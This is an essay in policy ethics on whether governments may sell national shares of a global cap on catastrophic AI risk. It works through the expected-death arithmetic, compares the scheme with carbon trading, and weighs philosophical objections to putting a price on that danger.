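# Whether a state may sell its citizens' exposure to catastrophic AI risk

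## What a state would be selling

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that developing or using artificial intelligence will do harm on an enormous scale, at worst by killing everyone. The danger crosses borders, so if a company loses control of a powerful system, the people who suffer may live in countries with no AI industry. Governments have dealt with air pollution, which also crosses borders, by capping total emissions and letting polluters trade permits, and several writers have proposed something similar for AI. Taken far enough, this idea would let a government sell its country's share of a global allowance for catastrophic risk, accepting money for a danger that its own citizens still bear. Some people would call that an ordinary act of government. Others would object that putting a price on the danger corrupts how people see it, that the terms could never be fair, or that no government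 has the authority to make the deal.

### The scheme

Suppose the world's governments agreed on a *risk cap*, an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that all AI development together may create in a given period, such as a year. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a single developer's risk tolerance as a budget that the developer may divide among capabilities. A risk cap would be a similar budget for the whole world.

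The governments would have to settle what counts as a catastrophe. Two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a fairly low threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they cover risks that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The most extreme case is *extinction risk*, the probability that everyone dies.

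The governments would then divide the cap by population. A country with 2 percent of the world's people would receive 2 percent of the permitted risk as its *national share*, in the form of *permits*, tradable units that each allow AI development creating a stated amount of risk. A government could give its permits to companies at home or sell them abroad. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI systems, while most people live elsewhere, so the market would have many possible sellers and a few eager buyers.

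The word "sell" is misleading in one respect, because the buyer gets a permission while the citizens keep their *exposure*, meaning their chance of being harmed if the catastrophe happens. A permit puts them in the same danger whether the company using it is in their own capital or on another continent.

### The nearest proposals

No such scheme exists, and no published proposal appears to contain all of its parts. There is not even an agreed limit on the speed of AI development. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord does not address how fast the companies develop AI. Earlier that month President Trump had rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI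 speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

The closest proposal in spirit is Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which appeared at the World Economic Forum in February 2026. It suggests tradable permits for compute, the processing power used to build and run AI systems. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them. Developers would need permits to cover their runs, and the number required would depend on independent evaluations, so a company with poor safeguards might need twice as many as a careful one for the same run. Companies would hold the permits, not states, and the permits would measure compute. Christoph warns that "Compute is not harm". Revenue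 from permit auctions could pay for auditing capacity and infrastructure in countries without frontier developers. Those countries would not be selling a right to endanger people, but they would receive money from a system that licenses a dangerous activity. National shares would make such payments the main purpose of the system instead of a side effect.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market to reduce the computations companies perform when they run AI models, which would cut energy use and emissions and let academics and small firms profit from their efficiency. Catastrophic risk plays almost no part in the design, but the paper's survey of carbon markets is useful for deciding how to hand out permits. The European Union, China, California and South Korea give permits away free, commonly in proportion to a company's past emissions or its current output. Applied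 to AI risk, either rule would give nearly all the permits to the countries that already lead in AI. Equal shares per person would instead give the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's people, roughly 4 percent of the permits, and its companies would have to buy more or slow down.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project offer as a recommendation, not a prediction, includes a cap-and-trade system among nations. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast episode about it, say that nations use cap-and-trade in compute to hold economic growth to one doubling a year and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, still puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 percent. Citizens would collect money from permits while running a grave risk, which is close to selling their exposure to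 it. But the plan caps the production of compute and robots, and its permits are not sales of a stated amount of risk.

A later AI Futures Project post, *How to pace the US frontier*, includes a limit on risk itself among four ways the American government could slow AI development. This option, the most ambitious of the four, would require each company to incur less than, for example, 1 percent existential risk per month, with compliance judged by a weighted average of outside assessors' estimates. It is effectively a risk cap for one country, without shares or trade. The more recent *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) returns to quantities that auditors can count. It would have companies log their computing workloads and disclose how much goes to making models more capable.

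### Using, selling or retiring a share

A government that holds a share of the permits can use them by letting domestic companies develop AI up to the permitted limit. It can instead sell them, or *retire* them by holding them unused permanently, so that nobody creates the risk they would have allowed.

A permit is by definition a fixed amount of risk, so a government adds the same risk to the world whether it uses its permits or sells them, and adds none if it retires them. Whether a sale makes anyone less safe therefore depends on what the government would otherwise have done with its share. If a country's AI industry would have used the whole share, and its companies stop after the sale, the world is exactly as dangerous as before and only the location of the work has changed. If a country has no AI industry, its permits would have gone unused, so selling them adds their full risk. In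 between, if the country would have used a fraction *u* of its share, the sale adds 1 − *u* of the share's risk. Most countries have no companies at the frontier, so for most of them *u* would be close to zero and nearly all of the risk would be new.

If other governments have spare permits for sale, a buyer refused by one can go to another, and the total number of permits used stays the same. A government that retires its share therefore lowers the world's risk by the full amount only when buyers want every permit on offer. Retiring permits under a cap still achieves more than restraint without one. In Gan's model of competing AI laboratories, which has no common limit, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less safety than a rule binding all of them, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Under a cap that binds, rivals cannot make up the difference.

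### The arithmetic

Let *R* be the risk cap, *N* the world's population, and *s* the seller's fraction of that population. Shares of the cap are allocated by population, so the seller's share is *sR*. Whoever uses the whole share adds *sR* to the probability of catastrophe. If the catastrophe kills everyone, this adds *sRN* expected deaths worldwide. The selling country has *sN* inhabitants, so *sR* × *sN* = *s²RN* of those expected deaths are its own.

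Take a cap of 1 in 1,000, a world population of 8.2 billion and a country with 2 percent of it, or 164 million people. Its share carries an added risk of 2 in 100,000. That comes to 164,000 expected deaths worldwide, of which 3,280 fall in the selling country. The other 98 percent fall on people whose governments were not party to the sale, apart from the buyer's. The fraction that falls abroad is always 1 − *s*, so small sellers trade almost entirely in other people's danger:

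| Seller's part of world population | Population | Added risk | Expected deaths worldwide | Expected deaths in the selling country | Part falling abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 8 | 99.9% |
| 2% | 164 million | 2 in 100,000 | 164,000 | 3,280 | 98% |
| 17% | 1.39 billion | 17 in 100,000 | 1.39 million | 237,000 | 83% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody can measure AI risk the way a regulator measures tonnes of carbon. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that under a ceiling on risk, outside assessors would have to judge the hazard itself. The figures also assume that the sale adds the whole share, as it does when the permits would otherwise have gone unused. If a country would have used half its share at home, selling adds half as much.

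Expected harm is a reasonable measure for this purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends it as the basis for limits on the misuse of AI, such as help with biological weapons, though not for the risks of automated AI research, which it handles separately. Adding up the probabilities of catastrophe from separate permits is only approximately correct, because strictly only hazards add. Gan converts a cumulative hazard *H* into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−*H*). At a hazard of 0.001 the probability is 0.0009995, so the correction is too small to matter. It would matter a great deal under a lax cap. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39, and permits under a cap near that level would have to be in units of hazard to add up properly.

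A yearly cap of 1 in 1,000 is strict compared with the figures that people in the field discuss, though it may sound reckless when everybody's life is at stake. The AI Futures Project arrived at its example of 1 percent a month by assuming three frontier companies. Three companies at that rate would create a risk of about 3 percent a month, which would use up the yearly cap in a day. If the yearly cap were 1 percent, every death toll in the table would be ten times as large.

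Under equal shares, if every country uses its permits, each country's permits put as much danger on the rest of the world as the rest of the world's permits put on it. In the worked example, the seller's share leads to 160,720 expected deaths among foreigners. The other shares carry 98 percent of the cap, and 2 percent of the people they endanger live in the selling country, so using them all leads to 160,720 expected deaths there. The two numbers are equal for a country of any size, since both are *s*(1 − *s*)*RN*. This balance does not settle whether agreeing to the cap would amount to consenting to the exchange, and it ends as soon as one country retires its permits while others keep using theirs.

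Suppose that buyers want every permit. If the country in the example retires its share, it gives up the whole sale price and prevents 164,000 expected deaths, only one in fifty of them among its own citizens. A government that counts only its citizens will weigh the price against 3,280 deaths, whatever money value it puts on them, and so will be more tempted to sell. Gan finds the same distortion among AI laboratories, each of which gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the risk its speed adds. With three laboratories, that share is a third, compared with a fiftieth for the selling country.

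### Carbon permits

A government that sells a carbon permit seems at first to be in the same position. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted abroad warms the seller's country as much as a tonne emitted at home. The seller receives the money but still bears its share of the harm, and most of the rest falls on third parties. The point about unused shares also applies. Christoph recalls that the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, at first handed out too many permits. When a company sells a permit it did not need to one that does need it, the sale adds emissions that would not otherwise have happened. Anyone who thinks selling AI permits is plainly wrong must therefore explain how carbon differs or condemn carbon markets too.

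The strongest candidate for a relevant difference between carbon permits and permits for catastrophic AI risk is the kind of harm they allow. One more tonne of carbon adds a little to a harm that is already under way, and a thousand tonnes add roughly a thousand times as much. In the worked example, the share of AI risk has a 0.002 percent chance of killing 8.2 billion people, including the seller's entire population, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected toll is 164,000 deaths, but no possible outcome has that toll. A carbon permit and an AI permit with the same expected harm may therefore have very different worst cases.

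Climate damage is also slow enough for people to correct their mistakes. European regulators saw that they had issued too many permits and tightened the cap, and by Christoph's account the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47 percent. An AI catastrophe could be sudden, and a government that discovered only then that its cap was too loose would have no later chance to tighten it. The AI Futures Project insists that assessors estimate the risk in advance, because judging it afterwards is useless when "a single failure is irreversible".

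Selling carbon permits and selling AI permits differ most in whether the state can repair the harm. A country that has sold carbon permits can spend the proceeds on sea walls, compensate farmers who lost their land, or pay to remove carbon from the air. A country that has sold AI permits can spend the proceeds on hospitals in the years before a catastrophe, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate and no treasury to pay from.

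## The case that a state may sell

Governments run some risks whose harms they could never compensate for, and most people do not think that alone makes those risks impermissible. No published work appears to defend the sale of a national share of AI risk, so a defender would have to draw on older arguments about pollution permits and accepting risk for pay. The defender could add that people already live with AI risk and receive nothing for it.

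### The same limit at lower cost

Economists used to treat pollution as a harm that one party does to another, and their usual remedy was to tax or restrain the polluter. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought this obscured the choice. A factory's smoke harms its neighbors, but stopping the smoke harms the factory, so somebody has to decide who should bear the loss. The law could give the neighbors a right to clean air, which the factory would have to buy, or it could give the factory a right to pollute, in which case the neighbors would have to pay for clean air. Fullerton (2001) describes the surprising result that the outcome is efficient either way, at least in some cases where property rights are well defined.

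Dales (1968), in *Pollution, Property and Prices*, proposed "markets in pollution rights". In such a market, public authorities first decide how much pollution is acceptable and then use prices only to meet that standard, as *Efficiency without Optimality* describes. Heutel and Kelleher (2024), in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, separate two claims that people often confuse. A pollution price is *efficient* if it equals the damage done by one more unit of pollution, and *cost-effective* if it meets a given target as cheaply as possible. Someone who defends the sale of AI permits needs to show only that it is cost-effective.

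Suppose a foreign company could earn $10 billion by using a batch of permits, while companies in the selling country could earn only $1 billion from the same batch. A sale at any price in between would benefit both sides, and the world would face the same risk whichever companies used the permits. Banning the sale would forgo $9 billion in gains.

Pollution markets have produced savings of this kind. *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (Schmalensee, Joskow and colleagues, 1998) found that the American acid rain program more than achieved its early goals, on time and at a lower cost than projected. By then most economists already supported emissions trading. In 1997, during negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, more than 2,000 economists signed a statement endorsing trade in emission allowances. The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel argued in the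 *New York Times* that trading would weaken the stigma attached to pollution. Most of the scathing letters that followed came from economists, including some of his colleagues, who told him he had failed to understand the efficiencies of trade.

The $9 billion example works because the seller's own companies would have used the permits. Most countries have no such companies, and their position closely resembles that of Russia and Ukraine in carbon trading. The Kyoto Protocol based those two countries' allowances on their emissions before their economies collapsed in the 1990s, which left both with a large surplus. Page (2011) reports in *Cashing in on climate change* that they stood to earn billions of euros by selling it to other countries. The buyers could then emit more without any Russian factory having to emit less.

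A surplus also drives down the price. In April and May 2006 the price of a European carbon allowance fell from €31 to €11, which Page attributes largely to confirmation that several countries had issued too many. AI permits would probably behave the same way, so a government would earn little by selling its own if spare permits were plentiful. Buyers would pay well only when they wanted every permit on offer, which is also when retiring a share would lower the world's risk by the full amount.

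A sale that benefits both sides can still harm others. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Selling permits that would otherwise have gone unused fails this test, since in the worked example 98 percent of the expected deaths fall abroad. Under a looser test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change is acceptable if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Heutel and Kelleher know of no moral philosopher who has accepted this test. It would allow the best-off people to be enriched at the expense of the worst-off, as long as full compensation was possible in principle.

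National shares also give each government less control than Coase's neighbors would have. Neighbors who own the right to clean air can stop the smoke by refusing to sell, but a country that holds 2 percent of the permits can stop only 2 percent of the permitted risk. When it sells, it bargains on behalf of its own citizens but also increases the danger to people in other countries.

The harm may change even if the total stays fixed. In the American sulfur market, according to Sundstrom (2015), dirty eastern coal plants bought permits from western ones, and more people lived downwind of the eastern plants. A uniform cut at both would have saved more lives. An AI laboratory's location makes little difference to the risk of extinction, but how careful it is could make a great deal. If regulators measured permits in something easier to count than risk, such as compute, a sale from a careful company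 to a reckless one would raise the danger without changing the recorded total.

### What the buyer acquires

Some critics of carbon markets object that nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody may sell it. The same objection sounds more serious against AI permits, because a government does not own its citizens' lives. *Carbon Trading* (Caney and Hepburn, 2011) answers the carbon version by treating a permit as a limited right of use that the community grants. A fishing license similarly lets an angler take some fish without owning the lake. Page likewise calls emission allowances "rights of access", which regulators can restrict, suspend or withdraw.

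If no government may hold a permit to endanger people, then issuing the permits under a treaty is already wrong, even if nobody sells one. Caney and Hepburn make a similar point about one such objection, which they say is really an objection to handing out rights to use the atmosphere, whether or not the holders can trade them. A critic who accepts a risk cap above zero has already accepted that somebody may create some risk.

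Caney and Hepburn divide objections to carbon trading into those about ethics, justice and effectiveness, and conclude that only the objections from distributive justice hold up. They take this as a reason to reform carbon markets, not abolish them. Beckerman and Pasek (2003) go further in *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*. They reject the views that pollution is inherently immoral and that money is the wrong measure of environmental goods. They also reject the complaint that selling "environmental indulgences" unfairly favors the rich. The philosopher Robert Goodin uses that phrase to compare such sales to the medieval Church's sale of pardons.

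The complaint about favoring the rich has some force against carbon markets as governments have run them. Until the policy changed in 2008, EU members could give away more than 90 percent of their allowances. Page cites an estimate that power companies in four countries gained between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion in the first year by charging customers for allowances the companies had received free. Distributing allowances in equal shares per person would avoid that injustice, and many of the sellers would be poor countries.

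It is harder to say whether a right to create a shared lethal risk is still only a right of use. Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher whose essay on ownership Caney and Hepburn cite, listed the liberty to destroy a thing as one of the features of owning it. A right of use normally excludes destruction. A tenant, for example, may live in a house but has to return it more or less intact.

The permit passes this test in one way. Its holder gains a right to do work that might end in a catastrophe, not a right to cause one, just as tenants may cook even though cooking carries a small risk of burning the house down. A driving license similarly lets people do something that may kill a pedestrian, without implying that anyone owns the pedestrian's life. So a government can issue or sell a permit without claiming to own anyone's life.

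But a tenancy or a driving license comes with other safeguards. The tenant may carry insurance, the landlord can evict, and a court can make a driver pay. Regulators could withdraw an AI permit at any time before the catastrophe, but no such remedy would be available after an extinction. In the worked example the chance of extinction is 2 in 100,000, small enough that the comparison with a stove is fair for the odds, though poor for the size of the loss. The comparison also assumes that whoever grants the right is entitled to put the house at risk. For AI that would have to be everyone exposed, so a treaty among some governments could not grant the right on behalf of people whose governments had not joined.

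### From free to paid

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue in *Markets without Limits* (2016) that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. When selling something is wrong, they argue, it is usually because nobody should have or do that thing at all, or because something about the particular deal is wrong, such as fraud or a broken promise.

The rule seems to help a government that wants to sell, because governments expose their people to deadly risks all the time. They send soldiers to wars that some will not survive, license coal plants whose smoke shortens lives, and set speed limits at which they know people will die. They could also let domestic companies use the whole national share for free. If all this is permissible, a defender of the sale may ask why the same amount of risk becomes wrong when a foreign company creates it and the citizens get paid.

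One answer is that in the familiar cases the people at risk also use what the risk makes possible. Drivers face danger from other drivers but also get where they are going sooner. Households downwind of a coal plant may get their electricity from it. Soldiers in a defensive war protect their own country. A cash sale does not give the exposed population this kind of benefit.

This difference matters less than it may seem to. If a government let a foreign firm run a dangerous chemical plant whose entire output was exported, and spent the royalties on schools, local people would get only money from the arrangement. Yet few would condemn it for that reason alone. They would want to know how dangerous the plant was, how much the firm paid and who received the money. Money can be a reciprocal benefit if it reaches the people at risk. Users of the best AI systems may also live anywhere, so citizens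 of the selling country might benefit from the buyer's work.

A bigger difference is that the government with the chemical plant can still inspect it and shut it down. Governments lower speed limits after a bad year and close power stations that turn out more dangerous than expected. A state that has sold its permits abroad cannot inspect the buyer's laboratory or stop its work unless the treaty or contract allows it to. These examples therefore support a sale in which the state keeps continuing control better than they support a simple transfer.

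Brennan and Jaworski's rule also applies only to acts that are permissible without payment, and it is not obvious that transferring the permits is such an act. If the country with 2 percent of the world's people gave its unused permits to a foreign company, it would put its own citizens and everyone else in more danger and get nothing in return. Most people would call that a betrayal of its duty to protect its citizens. Only the payment could make the transfer defensible, so a defender of the sale cannot assume that the unpaid transfer is permissible.

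The case for selling is stronger if it starts from domestic use, which many people accept. But officials hold their powers for a purpose, and taking money for using them can conflict with that purpose. A president may pardon a prisoner, but selling the pardon would be wrong even if every dollar went to the treasury, because a pardon is supposed to depend on mercy or justice. Hardly anyone objects when states sell licenses to use radio frequencies, because those licenses exist to allocate a valuable resource. Whether AI permits are more like pardons or radio licenses depends on why the treaty gave them to governments. If the treaty was meant to spread the gains from AI, a sale fits that aim well, but if it was meant to have each government guard its people against AI, a sale for revenue works against that aim.

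### A danger that people already bear unpaid

None of the developers now creating AI risk has had to buy a permit for it, though some of the people closest to the technology think the risk is large. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios report of 9 September 2026, collects several of their statements. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control.

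Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee that same Wednesday. He gave no overall figure, but wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Axios also cites older estimates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

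None of these figures is a measurement. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The figures also cover different outcomes over different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. But if Hubinger is even roughly right, the present risk is much larger than the one in the worked example. A 10 percent chance over ten years, spread evenly, is slightly more than 1 percent a year, about ten times the cap of 1 in 1,000.

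| Country of 164 million people | Yearly risk of extinction | Expected deaths among its citizens each year |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, at Hubinger's lowest figure | about 1.05% | about 1.7 million |
| Cap fully used, country sells its share | 0.1% | 164,000 |
| Cap fully used by others, country retires its share | 0.098% | 160,720 |

If the country joins the scheme and sells its permits, it faces a tenth of the danger it would face with no cap, and it gets paid as well. But all of the gain in safety comes from the cap, and the sale gives a little of it back. A defender of selling can reply that without trade there would be no cap. A treaty that limited American companies to about 4 percent of the permits and let them buy no more would have few supporters in Washington. If trade is what persuades the leading countries to sign, the sellers have helped to save far more lives than their permits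 put at risk.

That is a good reason for governments to allow trading when they write the treaty, but a much weaker reason for any one government to sell once the treaty is in force. A small country could retire its share without driving the leading countries out, as long as most other countries kept selling. The argument also takes as given a danger that the developers had no clear right to impose. They would be offering to reduce that danger only if other countries sold them permission for the rest.

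Payment still matters. If a factory has fouled a village's well for years and then starts to pay the villagers, they are better off than before, and the factory has at least recognized that it owes them something. But if the villagers could never refuse, the payment does not show that the factory may carry on.

By selling, the country also gives up part of its complaint against the developers. Before the sale, they endanger its citizens on their own responsibility and the government can protest, but afterwards they can point to a permit that the government sold them. Payment makes imposing the risk less bad, but anyone who defends the imposition as permissible must find the authority for it in something other than the payment.

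### What the defender still has to establish

The case needs a legitimate cap. Arguments about cost-effectiveness take the cap as given, so they cannot justify it. The same reasoning about gains from trade would apply under a far laxer cap. Even for carbon, Page concludes that a global network of trading schemes would be illegitimate without significant safeguards. His discussion assumes a market in which regulators auction all the allowances, base the number on the danger to be avoided and stop powerful countries from hoarding them. An AI treaty would need comparable rules and would also have to include the people whom the permitted work endangers.

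It also needs a *representative government*, one that acts for the people whose exposure it is selling. In the debate over carbon, the philosopher Henry Shue warned that a state might sell all its emission permits and leave its citizens without the emissions they need to live on. Caney and Hepburn take this worry seriously, but they offer no simple rule for states that meet their people's basic needs and share out emissions unjustly. They say much depends on whether trade improves the position of the people the state mistreats, whether refusing to trade would push the government to reform, and how much weight one gives to a country's self-determination. If a ruler sold AI permits and kept the money, his subjects would bear the added risk and get nothing in return.

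The last requirement is a *price that reaches the exposed*. A government could meet it within its own country by paying every citizen an equal dividend. Across borders, the result depends on what other governments do. Suppose buyers would pay $820 billion a year for all the permits under the cap. Because each country's share is proportional to its population, a government that sold its whole share could pay each citizen $100, whatever the country's size. If every government sold, everyone in the world could receive that sum for a risk that everyone shares. If the country with 2 percent of the world's people retired its permits while the others sold theirs, its citizens would receive nothing and still bear 98 percent of the risk that the cap allows.

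## The case that a price corrupts how the risk is seen

Some critics would object to the sale even if the cap were legitimate, the government represented its people and every citizen received an equal share of the money. They oppose putting any price on the danger, because they think people who buy and sell a harm come to mind it less, or to mind it in the wrong way. This objection comes from debates about pollution, but parts of it fit AI risk better.

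### From Kelman to Sandel

In the 1970s the United States cleaned up its air and water mainly by setting limits and punishing companies that broke them. Almost all economists thought this was the wrong approach, as Kelman (1981) noted in *Economists and the environmental muddle*. Many wanted the government to charge for pollution instead. Steven Kelman, a political scientist, was an early critic of that advice. Hajin Kim, who has tested the criticism in experiments, traces it from Kelman to Sandel on the podcast Taboo Trades. The critics argue that if people may pay to pollute, pollution becomes a commodity and loses some of its *moral stigma*, the shared judgement that an act is wrong and its doer blameworthy.

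Some supporters of pricing expected a similar effect and welcomed it. One advantage of market-based policies, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, is that they focus public debate on trade-offs "rather than simply on the evils of pollution".

In *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1981) raised the more practical objection that the economic approach makes governments react to hazards after the fact when they could prevent them. A scheme that charged AI companies for catastrophes would fail for this reason, since nobody could collect the money after an extinction. The objection is much less of a problem for a cap, which limits the danger in advance.

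Goodin set out the moral objections in detail in *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994). In his words, an economist who calls a pollution price efficient implies that the remaining damage is "actually right", while one who calls it only cost-effective can say that the damage is "merely all right". Goodin thought the objections applied even to this weaker claim, which defenders of AI permits rely on.

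Sandel's *New York Times* article appeared on 15 December 1997, just after the Kyoto conference. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997), a commentary in a political psychology bulletin, criticized the article and defended trading as a responsible way to confront global warming. Sandel returned to the limits of markets in his 1998 lectures, *What Money Can't Buy*, and in a 2012 book with the same title. In the book he makes three claims about trade in pollution rights: that a fee lacks the stigma of a fine, that rich countries can buy their way out of a duty, and that trade weakens the spirit of shared sacrifice that global cooperation may depend on.

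### Selling what is not for sale

Goodin's first objection to the Church's sale of indulgences is that only God could grant forgiveness, so the Church was selling something it did not own. According to Sharon Beder's *Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights* (1996), he thought governments likewise had no right to sell permission to destroy nature, which they hold at most as stewards.

The usual reply is that a permit grants only a right of use. Page (2011), in *Cosmopolitanism, climate change, and greenhouse emissions trading*, adds that a complaint of theft makes sense only if the scheme fails, because nobody has lost anything if trading helps to prevent dangerous warming. If dangerous warming happens anyway, the injustice lies in the failure to prevent it.

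This second reply does not carry over to AI. Governments set a carbon cap to stay clear of dangerous warming, so a scheme that works as intended prevents the harm. A risk cap allows some chance of catastrophe by design. Under the cap of 1 in 1,000, everyone could die even if every company held the right permits and every assessor did honest work. The scheme would still have worked as intended, because the governments would have sold that chance. The complaint is also stronger when the seller's own people stay exposed, since a government owes more to its citizens' safety than to an atmosphere it shares with everyone. How far its power over their lives extends is a question about authority, separate from this complaint about prices.

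Goodin also argues that some things cannot properly be sold, even by someone with a claim to them. There may be good reasons to let somebody pollute, such as meeting basic needs, but he thinks a high bid is not among them. He did not want one person's surroundings to depend on another's "unwarranted riches". A laboratory searching for new antibiotics and a company automating advertising might bid for the same AI permits. If the company is richer, it gets them, though the laboratory has a much better reason to run the risk. A treaty could prevent this by limiting who may bid, but it would then rely on something other than price to decide which dangers are worth running.

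He also points out, as Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx (2016) report in *Emissions trading ethics*, that someone who sells the conditions of life gives up what they need to use the money. Extinction would be the clearest case. But a country that sells exposure to a 2 in 100,000 risk will almost certainly be around to spend the money, and people accept larger risks when they take dangerous jobs. So the point does not show that accepting money for a small chance of catastrophe is senseless.

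### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant wrote that whatever has a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while whatever is above all price has a dignity. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly denies that what she calls higher goods are "indifferently substitutable" for a bundle of commodities worth the same amount. Heutel and Kelleher cite her example of a pet owner who would sell the animal to a laboratory for a high enough price. Such an owner does not value it as a pet.

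Anderson allows some trade-offs. She asks society to protect some natural places completely, so that people can value nature in the higher way there even if they exploit it elsewhere. This compromise is impossible for extinction risk. A country can log one forest and leave another untouched, but it cannot protect only some of its citizens from a catastrophe that kills everyone. If citizens wanted to show that their survival was not for sale, their government could retire its share, but in the worked example they would still face 98 percent of the danger.

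Page finds a gap in the argument from dignity. Kant was writing about persons, and the critics apply his reasoning to the air, natural processes and relations between generations. Page calls these extensions a "set of conceptual leaps" and thinks they need more defense than they have received. He also observes that people put prices on homes and pets they love. An owner may even ask a high price for a painting, hoping the buyer will look after it.

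The first of these replies is much weaker in the case of the AI sale, because a permit for catastrophic risk endangers persons directly and a critic does not have to extend Kant's idea to the atmosphere. The critic must still show that the price of the permit is a price for the persons. Caney and Hepburn deny the equivalent step for carbon. Dirix and colleagues illustrate the point with a hiker who pays to enter an ancient forest but does not suppose that the fee measures what the forest is worth. A $100 payment to each citizen might likewise be only the price of a permit.

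The economist Jonathan Aldred grants that this is possible in principle but argues that, in practice, attaching a price "sets up a rival account of value". In the worked example, if a country of 164 million people earned $100 per citizen from its share, it would take in $16.4 billion for permits that carry 164,000 expected deaths worldwide, or $100,000 per death. Counting only the 3,280 expected deaths among its own citizens, the figure would be $5 million. Nobody would have decided that a life was worth either amount, but a finance ministry could easily start comparing these figures with the cost of saving lives in hospitals.

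The figures would also change for reasons unrelated to danger. If investors lost interest in AI and the price of permits halved, the same expected death would seem to cost half as much. With air pollution, officials can check the impression the price gives against hospital admissions and air measurements. With AI, they would have only the assessors' disputed estimates, and the market price might look like the most reliable number available. Aldred's objection therefore seems stronger for AI than for carbon, though it supports keeping the price out of safety decisions more clearly than it supports banning the sale.

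### Fines and fees

Goodin also accuses the sellers of indulgences of making wrongs right. A permit gives its buyer official approval, whereas a fine is a punishment, and the longer the permission lasts, the harder it is to see the act as wrong. He warns that the polluter-pays principle can change from a demand that polluters repair the damage they caused into the excuse "because I have paid, I can now pollute".

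Sandel's first claim rests on the same distinction between a *fine*, which marks an act as wrong, and a *fee*, which is the price of an act that is allowed. A rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and shrugs off the fine has still done something wrong, and part of what is wrong with his attitude is that he treats the fine as a fee. In the 1997 article, which *Does paying to pollute make pollution seem less bad* quotes, Sandel warned that paying would make pollution "just another cost of doing business".

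But any rule short of a ban also permits some harm. If the law allows a factory to emit ten tonnes of sulfur dioxide and fines it for the eleventh, the factory faces no legal blame and pays nothing for the first ten. Trading schemes also include fines. In the European carbon market, a company that fails to hand in enough allowances pays a penalty for each missing one and must still supply it later. An AI scheme could likewise charge a fee for the permitted risk and impose a severe fine for anything beyond it.

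Sandel has partly changed his mind about carbon. Everyone emits carbon dioxide by breathing, so he no longer thinks emitting it resembles littering. He now wants to discourage excessive emissions, which he sees as part of a wasteful way of life.

Creating AI risk is harder to condemn than littering, because many acceptable activities, such as driving, also put other people in a little danger. But stigmatizing it makes more sense than stigmatizing people for exhaling carbon dioxide. No single breath could wreck the climate, whereas one company's work could, at least in principle, cause an AI catastrophe by itself, so there would be someone in particular to blame. Some people already stigmatize this work, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic.

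Dirix and colleagues suggest keeping some disapproval in the price by charging emitters who repeatedly buy extra allowances a rising tax, adjusted to their responsibility and means. An AI treaty could tax heavy buyers in the same way, but if the selling governments kept the revenue, they would profit most from the conduct they claimed to disapprove of most.

### Whether a paid government can still condemn

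A government that sold permits could still condemn a buyer who broke the rules. States, for example, sell liquor licenses and prosecute bars that serve children. An AI company that hid a dangerous test result or exceeded its permits could not use the purchase as a defense.

The government could also keep warning people about the risk it permits. Many governments tax cigarettes heavily and require health warnings on the packet, and few people think the tax makes the warnings dishonest. A government that sold AI permits could likewise say the work was dangerous and campaign for a lower cap. It would find it much harder to blame the buyer for doing what the permit allowed.

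Suppose an AI system killed 100,000 people in the selling country, and investigators found that the company that bought the permits had been careful and had stayed within them. If the government had opposed the treaty, it could accuse the company of imposing the danger on its people, but because it sold the permits, it would first have to explain to the bereaved why it took the money.

A government that gave its permits free to a domestic company would also authorize the danger, but it could defend its decision as a judgement that the work was worth the risk. If it sells the permits, citizens have reason to suspect that the payment decided the matter, and to doubt what the government told them about safety beforehand. The government is supposed to speak for the people in danger, so selling the permits makes it rather like a lawyer who has taken a fee from the other side. It may still represent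 them well, but they have less reason to trust it. This problem is worse when the seller's own people stay exposed, because they would need the government to complain on their behalf.

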